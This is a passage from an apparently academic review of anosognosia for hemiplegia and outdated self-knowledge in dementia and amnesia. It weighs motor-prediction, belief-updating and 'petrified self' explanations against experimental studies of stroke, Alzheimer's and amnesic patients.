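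The second explanation could undermine the argument that the coupling explains the belief. A man who thinks his paralysed arm works will try to draw with it, and trying may be enough to produce the motor plan that distorts the line. The coupling would then result from his denial, not cause it. Garbarini and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly show that the motor signal is the basis of the patients' awareness of moving. It would help to test aware patients within days of the stroke and encourage them to try to draw with the paralysed arm. If they showed coupling at first and lost it over the following weeks, that would be good evidence that a healthy motor system learns about paralysis and that the motor system in AHP does not.

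The amputees in Franz and Ramachandran's study also knew that their hand was gone, so a surviving motor plan cannot by itself make someone deny a loss.

### Knowing how the arm would move

Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis, in *Imagining the impossible*, tested a related ability in a larger group of eight patients with AHP, ten paralysed patients without it and 22 healthy people of similar age. Participants saw pictures of a wooden handle, half pink and half yellow, at various angles and said which half their thumb would mostly touch if they grasped it. Later they grasped a real handle at the same angles, and the researchers checked whether their grips matched their answers.

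A paralysed hand cannot grasp a handle, so the researchers worked out its natural grip from that of the good hand, its mirror image. Patients with and without AHP were both less accurate about the left hand than healthy people were. They were still right about 80% of the time, and the two patient groups did not differ.

So patients with AHP still know how the paralysed arm would move if it could, as do patients who accept that it can't. Both groups keep some motor knowledge from before the stroke. It isn't out of date in any harmful sense, because patients were asked how the hand would grip, not whether it could. The difference must lie in what patients with AHP do with this knowledge or in what happens when they try to act on it.

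### A rubber hand that stays still

*The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) tested more directly the link between intention and the false sense of having moved. The study included four patients with AHP and four paralysed patients without it, and used a realistic rubber hand that the patients took for their own left hand. The researchers either moved the rubber hand or kept it still. They told the patient to move the left hand, said that the experimenter would move it, or gave the patient no reason to expect movement. Then they asked, "Did your left hand move?"

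When the rubber hand stayed still, patients with AHP were more likely to say that it had moved if they had been trying to move it themselves. When they expected the experimenter to move it, or expected no movement, they had no particular trouble saying that it was still. The other patients did not claim that a still hand had moved, whatever their instructions.

The patients' error depended on their own intention to move the hand. Neglect cannot easily explain this, because the hand was in the same place in every condition and the patients could see that it was still when they expected the experimenter to move it. They were right in that condition, so they were not just reporting what they expected. Frith and Berti would predict this result, but it is difficult for Heilman to explain, because he thinks the intention is missing.

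The study had only four patients in each group, so it cannot show how many people with AHP would respond this way. The question was also about a movement in the previous few seconds. A false prediction might explain why a man says that his hand just moved without explaining why he says that he can climb stairs.

### Why does the mismatch go unnoticed?

If patients intend to move and predict the result, why does evidence that the arm is not moving have so little effect? Frith and colleagues suspected that feedback from the arm was missing. A.B., one of the three patients in the drawing study, is a problem for this idea, because A.B. denied the paralysis despite having no loss of touch or position sense on the standard tests. However, A.B. had neglect and may have ignored signals from the arm. Another patient in the study had severe loss of both senses and showed the same coupling, so the motor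 plan does not seem to depend on feedback from the arm.

Berti's explanation requires damage to the comparator, which her group places mainly in the premotor cortex. An influential 2005 study by her group linked AHP to damage there. But only one of the three patients in the drawing study had premotor damage. All three had damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain.

*Motor versus body awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2016) compared brain damage in 70 patients with paralysis on the left, 38 of whom had AHP. The researchers linked AHP in the early period to damage across a wide network, including the insula, parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and the white matter that connects brain regions. Cases that lasted more than 40 days were associated with still wider damage, although this comparison included only six short-lived cases and 14 lasting ones. The researchers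 suggest that "up-to-date" awareness of what one can do may depend on areas involved in inferring the current state of the body, so AHP seems to involve more than a single faulty comparator.

Another possibility is that patients have trouble with reality monitoring, the ability to tell what happened from what they only thought or imagined. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues report two tests of this ability in *The role of reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia*.

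In one test, participants read a word such as "pen" and then either saw a drawing of the object or imagined one inside an empty circle. Later they had to say which words they had seen, and whether they had seen or imagined the drawing. Ten patients with AHP did significantly worse than seven paralysed patients without it (p = 0.006), and worse than 20 healthy people. The other test used actions, such as pointing to the door. Participants performed some, imagined performing others and watched the experimenter perform the rest, and later had to say which was which. Healthy people did best, paralysed patients without AHP did worse, and patients with AHP did worst.

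The result for actions seems closer to the symptom, since mistaking a planned movement for a real one is much the same error. But only three patients with AHP took that test, and their difference from the other patients was barely significant (p = 0.048). *Reality monitoring in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2009), the original report, summarises the finding as a deficit in both groups of patients, including those aware of their paralysis, so the deficit can't by itself explain unawareness.

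The result for drawings is firmer, and it implies a fault unrelated to movement. This is hard to reconcile with the rubber-hand experiment, in which patients misjudged the hand only when they had meant to move it. Both could be right, because one study tested memory for where an image came from and the other tested whether patients noticed that a hand in front of them was still. Jenkinson and colleagues think that a failed movement check and poor reality monitoring combine, so that the patient gets a false impression of moving and then cannot check it. Neither test shows whether the patient's motor model dates from before the stroke.

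The comparator may also be adjustable. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* reports that healthy people became worse at spotting errors in their own movements after training with unreliable visual feedback. A stroke patient whose arm sends weak or garbled signals might come to discount them in the same way. If so, missing feedback could lead to a poor comparator, and the two would not be rival explanations.

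### Evidence from the first days after a stroke

The Bronx study is the main challenge to explaining AHP through motor prediction alone. Its investigators argue that if a false feeling of movement were the basis of the denial, most patients should consistently report one. But no more than half claimed to have moved on either task, and claiming to have grabbed the examiner's hand did not predict claiming to have lifted both arms.

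Most of the patients who said they had grabbed the hand also gave little support for the claim. When the investigators questioned them, two took it back. One said he had seen and felt the movement, and another described how it felt and said she had some control over it. The others were vague or unsure, or did not answer, and the investigators did not question one of them. They suggest that many such claims are confabulations, false answers that a person gives without intending to deceive. On this view, the left hemisphere makes up a plausible answer from the poor information it gets from the damaged right hemisphere.

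False claims of movement and denial of paralysis each occurred without the other. Some patients admitted that they had not grabbed the hand but still denied that they were paralysed. Of the 15 patients who had acknowledged the paralysis by the follow-up examination, four still claimed to have moved the arm when they tried. Patients who claimed to have lifted both arms were more likely to have acknowledged the paralysis a week later. If false predictions kept the denial going, we would expect them to have been less likely to do so.

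A defender of Frith or Berti could reply that patients a day after a major stroke are often drowsy and changeable, so their answers are a poor guide to any stable mechanism. The patients in the drawing study had denied their paralysis for at least four weeks, by which time most people with AHP have recovered. They may well be the minority in whom the prediction has failed to update. The Bronx investigators think that the early days best show what causes AHP, and that lasting cases may reveal why the usual recovery fails. That seems sensible, and it makes motor prediction a better candidate for explaining why some patients don't recover than for explaining why so many deny their paralysis at first. Testing this would require giving the same patients a task such as the drawing one in the first days and again weeks later, but Garbarini and colleagues tested theirs only in the later period.

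Motor prediction also does not explain some of what patients say when they are not trying to move. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a finding by Anthony Marcel and colleagues that some patients overrate their own ability to walk in their present state, but answer more accurately when asked how well the examiner could walk in that state. Both answers depend on the same facts about the patient's body, and neither involves a command to the legs. Some patients also admit more when asked whether the arm is ever "naughty" than when asked whether it is weak. The wording of a question should not affect a comparator that checks movements.

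Garbarini and colleagues accept that a surviving motor plan may not fully explain AHP. They find it unclear why patients insist that they can do everyday tasks they have repeatedly failed at. They suggest that emotion may play a part, or that a surviving plan may be enough if patients also cannot update their knowledge of their body's current state.

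## Why a failed attempt does not correct the patient's belief

A man with AHP who has just tried to clap and failed has good evidence that he can't clap. The comparator theories suppose that he doesn't notice the failure. But he may notice it and still believe that he can clap. Some patients in the Bronx study reacted much like this.

To tell these cases apart, an examiner has to ask the patient two questions after the attempt. The answer to "How well did you do it?" is a judgement of one attempt, while the answer to "How well could you do it?" is a prediction about an ability. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, had 64 paralysed stroke patients rate their performance right after each test, and asked them about their abilities separately in an interview. Kirsch and colleagues later designed an experiment around this difference to calculate how far a failure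 should change a patient's prediction.

### Gloves, cutlery and a shirt

The study included 26 patients from seven London stroke wards, all within four months of a first stroke in the right hemisphere that had paralysed the left side. Eleven had anosognosia for hemiplegia (AHP) and 15 did not. Each patient tried two of three everyday actions that need both hands: putting on gloves, using a knife and fork as if to cut a steak, and buttoning a shirt.

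The experimenter put the object on a table, 30 cm to the left or right of the patient's midline. The patient predicted how well he could do the action "in your current state", from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely well), and then had up to a minute to try. Afterwards he rated how well he had done it and immediately made the same prediction again. With every rating he also said how confident he was, from 0 to 5. After a break of at least 20 minutes, he repeated the steps with a different object on the other side.

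None of the patients could do any of the actions, so the right answer was always 0. Because many patients with AHP also have neglect, Kirsch and colleagues expected them to be worse at noticing and learning from failures on the left.

### How much one failure should change a prediction

A good cook who burns one dinner is still a good cook, and he would be foolish to forget years of good dinners. How far he should revise his opinion of himself depends on how sure he was beforehand and on how reliable he takes the new evidence to be. The standard formula for belief updating, which comes from Bayesian statistics, is:

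new estimate = prior + [evidence precision / (evidence precision + prior precision)] × (observed − prior)

The prior is the patient's prediction before the attempt, and the observed score is his own rating of the attempt. Precision is the inverse of uncertainty, so information a person trusts has high precision. The fraction in brackets is the weight of the new evidence, which ranges from 0 (the person ignores it) to 1 (he adopts it completely).

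In one version of their model, Kirsch and colleagues used the confidence ratings as a measure of precision. Suppose a patient predicts a score of 8 with a confidence of 5, then fails and rates the attempt 1 with a confidence of 4. The weight given to the new rating is 4 / (4 + 5), or about 0.44. That rating is 7 points below his prediction, so the new estimate is 8 − 0.44 × 7, or about 4.9. If he then predicts 4.9 for his next attempt, he is updating sensibly, given how sure he was of each score. A prediction of 7 or 8 would suggest that he had hardly counted the failure.

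The other version replaces the weight with 1 / (1 + neglect score). The neglect score is the average of two paper tests, in which patients cross out lines or mark the middle of a line. Kirsch and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 (no bias) to 100 (the greatest possible bias). The same patient, with a prior of 8 and an observed score of 1, would then predict:

| Neglect score | Weight of the failure | New estimate |
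|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 7.9 |

The formula's predictions depend heavily on the scale of the neglect score. If the score ran from 0 to 1, a patient halfway along it would predict 3.3, and neglect would allow more correction than the confidence ratings do. That would not fit the results, because the neglect version came closer to patients whose predictions were higher than the confidence version allowed. On the 0–100 scale, however, the formula is crude and implies that anyone with more than slight neglect learns almost nothing from a failure.

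### What the patients predicted next

Before trying, patients with AHP made much higher predictions of their own performance than the other patients did (p < 0.001). The side the object was on made no significant difference (p = 0.89). Patients who scored as more unaware on a standard clinical scale also tended to make higher predictions (r = 0.59), which suggests that the task measured unawareness.

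After trying, most patients with AHP recognised that they had failed. They rated the attempt well below their predictions (F(1,9) = 19.9, p = 0.002), and the drop was about as large on the left as on the right (p = 0.55 for the difference). Kirsch and colleagues had not expected this. Neglect did not seem to stop patients from noticing a failure once the experimenter had drawn their attention to it.

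When patients predicted again, their new predictions for the left side were significantly higher than the ratings they had just given the attempt (t(10) = −3.87, p = 0.003). Most moved back towards their old belief, and only three kept to what they had just observed. On the right, only three patients raised their ratings, and the average rise was not significant (t(9) = −1.46, p = 0.18). The difference between the sides was significant, though only just (F(1,9) = 5.71, p = 0.040).

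On the left, patients' predictions were also higher than the confidence formula gave (p = 0.042), and the neglect formula came significantly closer (p = 0.008). On the right, neither formula was clearly wrong. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that neglect reduces how much patients use an error they have noticed, and that patients cannot report this reduction when asked how confident they are.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Each patient had a single neglect score, which went into the formula for both sides, so the formula cannot explain why patients learned more on the right. Its success on the left mostly shows that patients went back to something close to their old prediction, which we can see without a formula. The evidence against the confidence formula is also weak. Kirsch and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 1.8, which means the data were only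 1.8 times as likely if the formula was wrong as if it was right.

### Limits of the experiment

The study had only eleven patients with AHP, and each made one attempt on each side, with a different object for each. A patient who found gloves easier to imagine than shirt buttons could have shown a difference between the sides that had nothing to do with attention. Kirsch and colleagues varied which object went on which side but could not balance this perfectly. They also didn't restrict where patients looked.

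The study doesn't show how much people normally change their predictions after a failure. The 15 patients without AHP predicted scores close to 0 from the start, so they had almost nothing to correct. A healthy person who failed once at buttoning a shirt would probably also predict a better score than the one they just got, and it would help to know how much better.

The wording of the question is another difficulty. Kirsch and colleagues interpret the second prediction as a belief about what the patient could do at other times and places, such as at home the following week, but they asked about his current state, minutes or seconds after he had failed. Some patients may have answered a more general question than the one they heard, as Carruthers would expect of people who answer from a representation of their usual body.

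The researchers also compared patients' brain damage with their predictions. High predictions after a failure on the left were associated with damage to the insula, nearby parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, and a tract that links attention areas at the back and front of the brain. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because 26 patients are too few for reliable mapping, but it agrees with a much larger study. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) examined 174 patients and linked AHP to damage in this attention network, a circuit for preparing movements, and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory.

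### Recognising the paralysis only while trying

Neurologists distinguish three levels of awareness of a deficit. A patient with intellectual awareness can say in a general way that he has had a stroke or has some difficulty. A patient with emergent awareness recognises a deficit only during an attempt that exposes it. For example, he realises that he can't clap only when he tries to. A patient with anticipatory awareness knows about the deficit before he tries, and can ask for help or find another method. Most of the patients with AHP in the London study showed emergent awareness on at least one side.

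D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2017) tracked this change in *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Eight patients with AHP and eight without tried 20 actions that were impossible for them, such as walking, sharpening a pencil or lifting a tray of glasses. The patients rated their ability in an interview, just before the attempt with the objects in front of them, during the attempt, and after it.

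Patients with AHP rated themselves more realistically during the attempt than in the interview (p < 0.01) or just before trying (p = 0.05), and they stayed more realistic immediately afterwards. The other patients' ratings did not change.

D'Imperio and colleagues also tested whether the improvement spread by asking patients, before and after each block of ten actions, about their condition in general and about seven actions that were not in the experiment, such as clapping. Patients with AHP were slightly more aware after a block than before it (p = 0.04), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). With eight patients, a real but modest effect could easily miss significance. Still, ten failures in one session did little to change patients' views of what else they could do.

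In the same study, patients with AHP were more realistic about whole-body actions, such as standing up, than about actions with the hands (p < 0.01). They practised whole-body movements every day in physiotherapy but rarely attempted two-handed tasks in hospital. D'Imperio and colleagues suggest that the patients may nonetheless have learned something from the daily failures. However, all of them used wheelchairs, which also gave them a fairly obvious clue that they could not walk.

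The patients with AHP also rated their abilities lower for dangerous actions, such as cutting their nails with scissors, and so did the patients without AHP. This might reflect better awareness under threat, but the researchers acknowledge that people who don't want to do something dangerous may simply say they can't.

Some patients do not learn even during an attempt. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, asked 12 patients with AHP to try five two-handed actions, including tying a knot and dealing cards. Three patients met the criterion for emergent awareness. One of them usually realised she had a problem as soon as the researchers asked her to act, before she tried. Three others never realised it before or during an attempt, and admitted trouble only afterwards, if at all. Moro and colleagues set the criterion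 at the top quarter of their own patients' scores, so three in 12 is not an estimate of how common emergent awareness is.

The same 12 patients also picked up large objects, including a tray with six glasses. All said they would use both hands, but five gripped near enough to the middle to suggest that they were allowing for the paralysis. One doubt about the tray evidence that Carruthers relies on was that neglect might explain a grip at the edge. This study helps with that doubt because five patients with neglect but without AHP did the same task, and all gripped close to the middle.

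None of the five patients who adjusted their grip was among the three with emergent awareness. Across the group, patients who did well on one test tended to do badly on the other (r = −0.68, p = 0.014). So a patient may have information about his paralysis that guides his hand but does not affect what he says, and failing at an action will not necessarily make him acknowledge the paralysis.

### What this implies for the stored self-model

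Carruthers asks what prevents these patients from revising their stored representation of the healthy body. For many of them, the London experiment rules out a lack of information about the failure, because they reported it. They made a new prediction within moments, and for the left side they took little account of what they had just reported.

This is fairly good evidence for distinguishing the two kinds of representation. A judgement of one attempt draws on current information, which is often accurate, while a prediction draws at least partly on something older. It also makes it harder to explain AHP entirely through a comparator that misses errors, because if a patient rates his attempt at 1 out of 10, some process has registered the error.

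The results on the right side are more ambiguous. Patients' predictions stayed low there, which could mean that the failure had revised the stored representation. Or patients may have answered from the attempt they had just made, and gone back to the stored representation an hour later. We can't tell which, because Kirsch and colleagues took the new prediction immediately. The timing matters because people with Alzheimer's disease sometimes correct a prediction after a test and then lose the correction.

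A patient may notice a failure but blame it on the circumstances. One of the London patients knew how to put on gloves, had just been unable to do it, and said that at home "this would be no problem". If the hospital is the cause, the failure is not evidence that the patient has lost the ability. Healthy people reason this way too. A man who can't button his shirt with frozen fingers does not conclude that he has lost the ability.

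Langer and Bogousslavsky note that patients often attribute their paralysis to another past or present ailment. One of D'Imperio's patients conceded that he moved his left arm less than his right, but he blamed pain and was sure he could manage daily life without help. In terms of the formula, such a patient observes the failure accurately but gives it hardly any weight.

Fotopoulou and Besharati distinguish two levels of inference, one about what is happening here and now and one about the self at other times and in other situations. Normally the two inform each other. When they stop doing so, the brain can explain away an error about the present without changing the general belief. Kirsch and colleagues take a similar view, and think that patients do not experience errors on the neglected side as important beyond the moment.

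The low weight given to a failure may well explain why a single attempt doesn't correct the belief, but it can't alone explain why some patients remain unaware for months. For the patient in the table with a neglect score of 50, the old belief counts for about 50 times as much as one failure. If he remembered every failure, his prediction would have fallen halfway after 50 of them, from 8 to 4.5. A paralysed man who tries to dress, wash and stand up could reach 50 failures within days. Kirsch and colleagues did not test repeated attempts, so this is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that a low weight would slow recovery, which fits the many patients who recover within weeks. Lasting AHP requires an additional factor, such as patients forgetting their failures or repeatedly explaining them away.

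Another possible explanation is that patients have a general difficulty giving up beliefs. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, gave patients a word puzzle with increasingly informative clues. After each clue, patients guessed the word and rated their confidence. Those with anosognosia for hemiplegia were overconfident from early on, and often kept a guess that a new clue had contradicted. The puzzle had nothing to do with arms or neglect, so the result suggests a problem with revising beliefs of any kind.

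I doubt that it can carry the whole explanation.

 

All the patients found the right word after the last clue, which gave the answer away, and an arm that never moves would seem to be equally clear evidence of paralysis. A general difficulty would also affect both sides of the table equally, but the difficulty found in London did not.

Training can help patients who notice their failures come to believe that they are paralysed. *Error-based training and emergent awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Moro and Scandola, 2015) describes four patients who still had AHP in the chronic phase after a stroke. They tried specific actions, analysed their errors and discussed why they had failed. All four became more aware of their motor problems, and some also improved more generally. The discussion may be the important part, because it makes it harder for a patient to blame the hospital or the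 pain. A review by Kim and colleagues likewise found that error-based training produced more lasting gains than treatments for neglect.

The gains are not always steady or welcome. Gainotti describes a patient who became more aware of his paralysis by watching videos of himself, was extremely distressed, and eventually tried to avoid further sessions. Gainotti takes such cases as support for his view that patients deny their paralysis because they can't tolerate the truth. That could explain why a patient discounts a failure instead of learning from it. But the London patients mostly did take the failure into account when the gloves were on the right side of the table, and the truth is presumably no easier to bear in that case.

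## Outdated self-knowledge in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia

A stroke patient who says he can move his paralysed arm may be describing himself as he was a few weeks earlier, but he may also be saying what he wishes were true or what is true of most people. His answer would be the same in each case, so it can't show that he took it from an outdated self-model. A better test would ask about something that varies from person to person and that the illness has changed, so that an outdated answer can be distinguished from a wishful or generic one.

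Personality meets both conditions, because dementia often changes it and relatives can usually describe what the patient used to be like. Researchers can then compare the patient's self-description with both the present and the former personality. A mismatch with the present personality can show only that the patient is wrong. If the self-description also closely matches the former personality, an outdated self-model explains the error much better than guessing or general confusion.

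### A woman who described her former self

Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) made this comparison with K.R., a 76-year-old former school guidance counsellor, in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*. She scored 9 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function, on which a score below 23 is definitely abnormal. She could not name a pencil, and she forgot what had been on her mind moments before. She sometimes believed that her late husband was alive, and her estimates of how long she had lived in her care home ranged from two months to 14 years.

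The psychologists gave K.R. a list of traits, such as "stubborn", and asked whether each one described her. They repeated the test two weeks later. Her daughter and a caregiver rated her on the same traits, and the daughter did so again for the time before the disease. The son-in-law also rated K.R.'s earlier personality. The correlations with K.R.'s own ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, were:

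| Ratings compared with K.R.'s own | Correlation |
|---|---|
| K.R. herself, two weeks apart | .86 |
| Caregiver, K.R. as she was now | −.11 |
| Daughter, K.R. as she was now | .31 |
| Daughter, K.R. before the disease | .59 |
| Son-in-law, K.R. before the disease | .79 |

K.R.'s answers hardly changed in two weeks, so she was clearly not guessing. They matched her family's memory of her much better than they matched her caregiver's impression of her. Her family said her personality had changed dramatically, but she seemed unaware of it.

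Klein and colleagues also asked K.R. to rate the caregiver, whom she had known for two and a half years, and her ratings are some evidence against the possibility that she simply agreed with every flattering word. They changed a good deal between sessions (.34) and had little to do with how he rated himself (.18). Two healthy women of about her age, who lived in the same home and had known him about as long, agreed with him well (.73 and .68). K.R. did much better with her daughter, whom she had known long before the disease (.65). If she had been giving pleasant answers about everybody, her ratings of the caregiver should have been steadier. She might still have had a flattering picture of herself in particular, as many healthy people do.

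The figures are also uncertain. Klein and colleagues report that the correlation of .31 was not significant even at the 10% level, which implies a list of no more than about 30 traits. With so few traits, the difference between .31 and .59 could be due to chance, and these are the only two figures that compare K.R.'s past and present personality as rated by the same person. The son-in-law's .79 is higher, but Klein and colleagues report no ratings from him of K.R.'s current personality. Both relatives also rated K.R.'s past personality from memory, and their memories may have been too favorable.

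### A man who learned what he had become

The case of an amnesic patient known as K.C. makes it harder to accept the obvious explanation that K.R. never learned she had changed because she couldn't form new memories. According to *Priming in Retrograde Amnesia* (1988), K.C. rode his motorcycle off the road on the way home from work and was unconscious for about 72 hours. When doctors examined him in 1986, they were struck most by his apathy and lack of emotion.

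K.C. lost his episodic memory, which is memory for particular events in one's life, and could not recall anything that had happened to him before or after the accident. The accident also changed his personality profoundly. More than ten years later, the psychologist Endel Tulving had K.C. rate himself on a list of traits and compared the results with ratings by his mother. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that K.C.'s ratings were comparable to his mother's ratings of his present personality, but not of his past one.

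Tulving concluded in 1993 that K.C. had updated his general knowledge about himself, the kind of knowledge a person can have without remembering when he learned it, such as that Paris is in France. Klein and Gangi, in *The multiplicity of self*, also think that the brain stores summaries of a person's traits separately from memories of events. If they are right, K.R.'s poor memory for events can't by itself explain her outdated self-description. Klein and colleagues suspect that her disease had damaged whatever normally updates the summaries. But comparing her with K.C. isn't quite fair, because he had more than a decade to get used to a sudden change, whereas her doctors had diagnosed her only in 2000 and her disease was still progressing.

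Other cases of amnesia seem to support the same conclusion but cannot test it. Klein and Gangi describe D.B., a 79-year-old man. After a cardiac arrest deprived his brain of oxygen, he could not recall anything he had ever done. His self-ratings agreed with his daughter's ratings of him (.64) at least as well as the self-ratings of healthy people his age agreed with another person's ratings of them (.57). But Klein and Gangi report no change in D.B.'s personality, so an outdated self-model would have produced the same ratings as a current one.

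W.J., a student, temporarily forgot her first term at college after a concussion. Her personality had changed since high school, and while she was amnesic, her description of herself fit her college personality better than her earlier one. This is good evidence that people can keep recent self-knowledge without remembering the events it came from. But W.J. had acquired that knowledge before the injury, so her case can't show that people can acquire new self-knowledge while amnesic.

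Juskenaite and colleagues doubt that K.C. had updated his stored self-model. They think a person can judge a trait without looking up stored information. A man who wants to know whether he is independent can imagine a problem and notice whether he feels inclined to solve it alone. They call this introspective computation. K.C. could have answered correctly in this way even if his stored self-model dated from before the accident. To test the idea, researchers would have to question patients soon after a personality change, before the patients had time to learn about it. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

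They explain K.R.'s error similarly. She may have been able to imagine how she would behave but unable to see that other people would judge the behaviour badly, so she kept giving herself the good traits she used to have. This is plausible, but it does not explain why she failed to learn what her caregiver was like, since people can't use introspection to judge somebody else. Klein and colleagues can explain both errors with one fault, although knowledge of oneself and knowledge of others don't always fail together. D.B. knew his own traits but had lost track of his daughter's.

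### Groups of patients

Single cases can't show how common outdated self-descriptions are. In *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005) studied 10 people with early Alzheimer's disease, 12 with frontotemporal dementia and 11 healthy older people. Frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain and often changes behaviour before memory. Everyone completed a questionnaire that scored their current personality on eight traits. A close relative, usually the spouse, completed it about them twice, once for the present and once for the time before the disease. For healthy people, the second questionnaire covered the time before retirement or five years earlier.

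For each trait, the researchers checked whether the group's average self-rating was closer to the relatives' average for the past or for the present. They counted a difference of less than two points as unclear.

| Group | Closer to former self | Closer to present self | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 4 traits | 2 traits | 2 traits |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 6 traits | 0 traits | 2 traits |
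| Healthy | 0 traits | 4 traits | 4 traits |

The frontotemporal count is slightly high because it includes dominance, where the difference was only 1.8 points. Rankin and colleagues treated an equal difference on another trait as unclear.

The Alzheimer's patients had a partly outdated view of themselves. They rated themselves about 12 points less submissive than their relatives now found them (ten points is one standard deviation), but within a point of how submissive they used to be. Their ratings of how outgoing they were were similarly outdated. But they had noticed most of their largest change, a fall of about 17 points in dominance. So these patients had trouble revising some parts of their self-model and not others, like the stroke patients who admit one deficit and deny another.

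Averages can also mislead in a group this small. If one patient overrates his warmth and another underrates it, the errors can cancel out, and the average rating may match the group's former personality even though no individual's rating matches his own.

The frontotemporal patients' answers are harder to interpret, because an outdated self-model and ordinary vanity would produce similar ones. These patients had become colder and more withdrawn, so describing their former selves was also more flattering, and they did tend to exaggerate their good qualities. A patient whose illness had made him nicer would be a much better test, because an outdated self-model would make him describe himself as more disagreeable than he now was. The Alzheimer's patients knew that they had become less dominant, which is some evidence against vanity in their case.

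In a larger study, *Dorsomedial prefrontal metabolism and unawareness of current characteristics of personality traits* (2014), Jedidi, Feyers and colleagues compared 37 Alzheimer's patients with healthy people. The patients were unaware of aspects of their current personality, which the researchers attributed mainly to difficulty in seeing themselves from another person's point of view. The study did not find that the patients described their former selves. According to Juskenaite and colleagues, the patients' ratings of both their current and past personality differed significantly from their relatives' ratings.

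We would expect this result if patients were judging themselves badly, and it counts against the idea that their self-model stopped updating at the onset of the disease. Updating could instead fail gradually, leaving a self-model that is out of date on some traits and current on others, and so matches neither set of ratings. This version of the hypothesis is much harder to refute, and researchers would need relatives' ratings from several points in the illness to test it.

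### The petrified self

In 2009 Daniel Mograbi, Richard Brown and Robin Morris proposed that people with Alzheimer's disease have a "petrified self", a stable but outdated picture of themselves. The disease damages the hippocampus early, and the brain needs the hippocampus to form new memories, so patients add little new information to this picture. They keep their old knowledge about themselves much longer, especially general facts rather than memories of particular events.

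Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, explain outdated self-knowledge with the Cognitive Awareness Model. It includes a "personal data base", which stores information about oneself separately from other general knowledge. *Multi-modal Neuroimaging Phenotyping of Mnemonic Anosognosia in the Aging Brain* describes how people normally update it. When someone forgets a friend's name, their brain compares the lapse with what the personal data base contains about their memory. If the two don't match, they become aware of the problem, and their brain revises the stored information.

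In this model, a person can be unaware of a deficit for different reasons. In executive anosognosia, the brain doesn't monitor performance properly, so the woman never registers the lapse as a failure. In mnemonic anosognosia, she registers it, but her personal data base isn't updated. Lenzoni and colleagues attribute a third form, primary anosognosia, to broken connections within the system. They think the mnemonic form is the main one in Alzheimer's disease.

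The personal data base does much the same job as Carruthers's stored representation of the body. But the theory of the petrified self has an advantage over his because it identifies what stops the revision and predicts that patients will notice their failures when they happen, then lose the insight as the memory fades.

### How long a correction lasts

Stewart, McGeown and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease*, tested this with 23 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy older people, who had to learn pairs of words. Participants estimated their own performance before the test, immediately afterwards and an hour later. The patients tended to overestimate their performance at first and became more accurate straight after the test, but an hour later they were as inaccurate as at the start. The London experiment with stroke patients could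 not have detected this relapse.

An earlier study with a shorter delay had less clear results. Ansell and Bucks gave 18 Alzheimer's patients three lists of ten words and, after a short break, asked them to predict how they would do on a fourth. Their predictions had gone back up slightly, but the rise was not significant (p = .10) and left them somewhat below their first predictions.

In *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is caused by a failure to transfer*, Silva, Pinho and colleagues tried to change patients' expectations over a much longer period, by giving 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease six weeks of memory training. One group did exercises and heard after each session how they had done. Another wore a camera and looked through its pictures, and a third kept a diary. Before and after the training, patients heard a list of 12 words four times and predicted each time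 how many they would recall.

Patients' first predictions averaged about five or six words, but no group recalled more than 3.64 words on average on the first attempt. These predictions had almost no relation to what each patient then recalled (r = .04). From the second attempt onwards, the correlations rose to between .40 and .49, so patients were using what they had just experienced. Six weeks later, their first predictions were too high again. The average had risen from 5.07 to 5.86, and it rose about as much in the diary group, whose memory had got worse, as in the groups whose memory had improved. Even explicit feedback after every session did not make the first prediction more accurate.

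Silva and colleagues think that the patients retained some information about their performance but never built it into their longer-term view of themselves. If so, forgetting does not fully explain their outdated self-knowledge.

These experiments are good evidence that corrections don't last, but weaker evidence that patients go back to an old self-model, because nobody had measured how well the patients could learn word lists before they fell ill. Silva and colleagues note that healthy people make similar first predictions. This could mean that patients are describing the memory they used to have, or that most people guess a middling number on an unfamiliar test. The study had no healthy group to help decide between these explanations.

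### Limits of the idea

Lenzoni and colleagues accept that memory is only part of the explanation. Most of the brain-imaging studies they review link unawareness in Alzheimer's disease to the frontal lobes, which help people monitor their own performance, and several find weakened connections between frontal areas and the memory areas of the temporal lobe. If patients monitor themselves poorly, the personal data base may receive too little new information to stay up to date. Rankin and colleagues' study gives a strong reason to take this possibility seriously, because the patients with frontotemporal dementia had the most outdated self-descriptions, and memory loss is not usually prominent early in that disease.

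Lenzoni and colleagues also reject reading "petrified" as unable to change. In one study they cite, people with mild dementia could still draw on their memories to maintain a life story, and were more concerned than healthy people about whether they were still the same person. They apply the metaphor only to what people say when asked about themselves, not to other aspects of the self such as awareness of the body, which may survive into the last stages of the disease.

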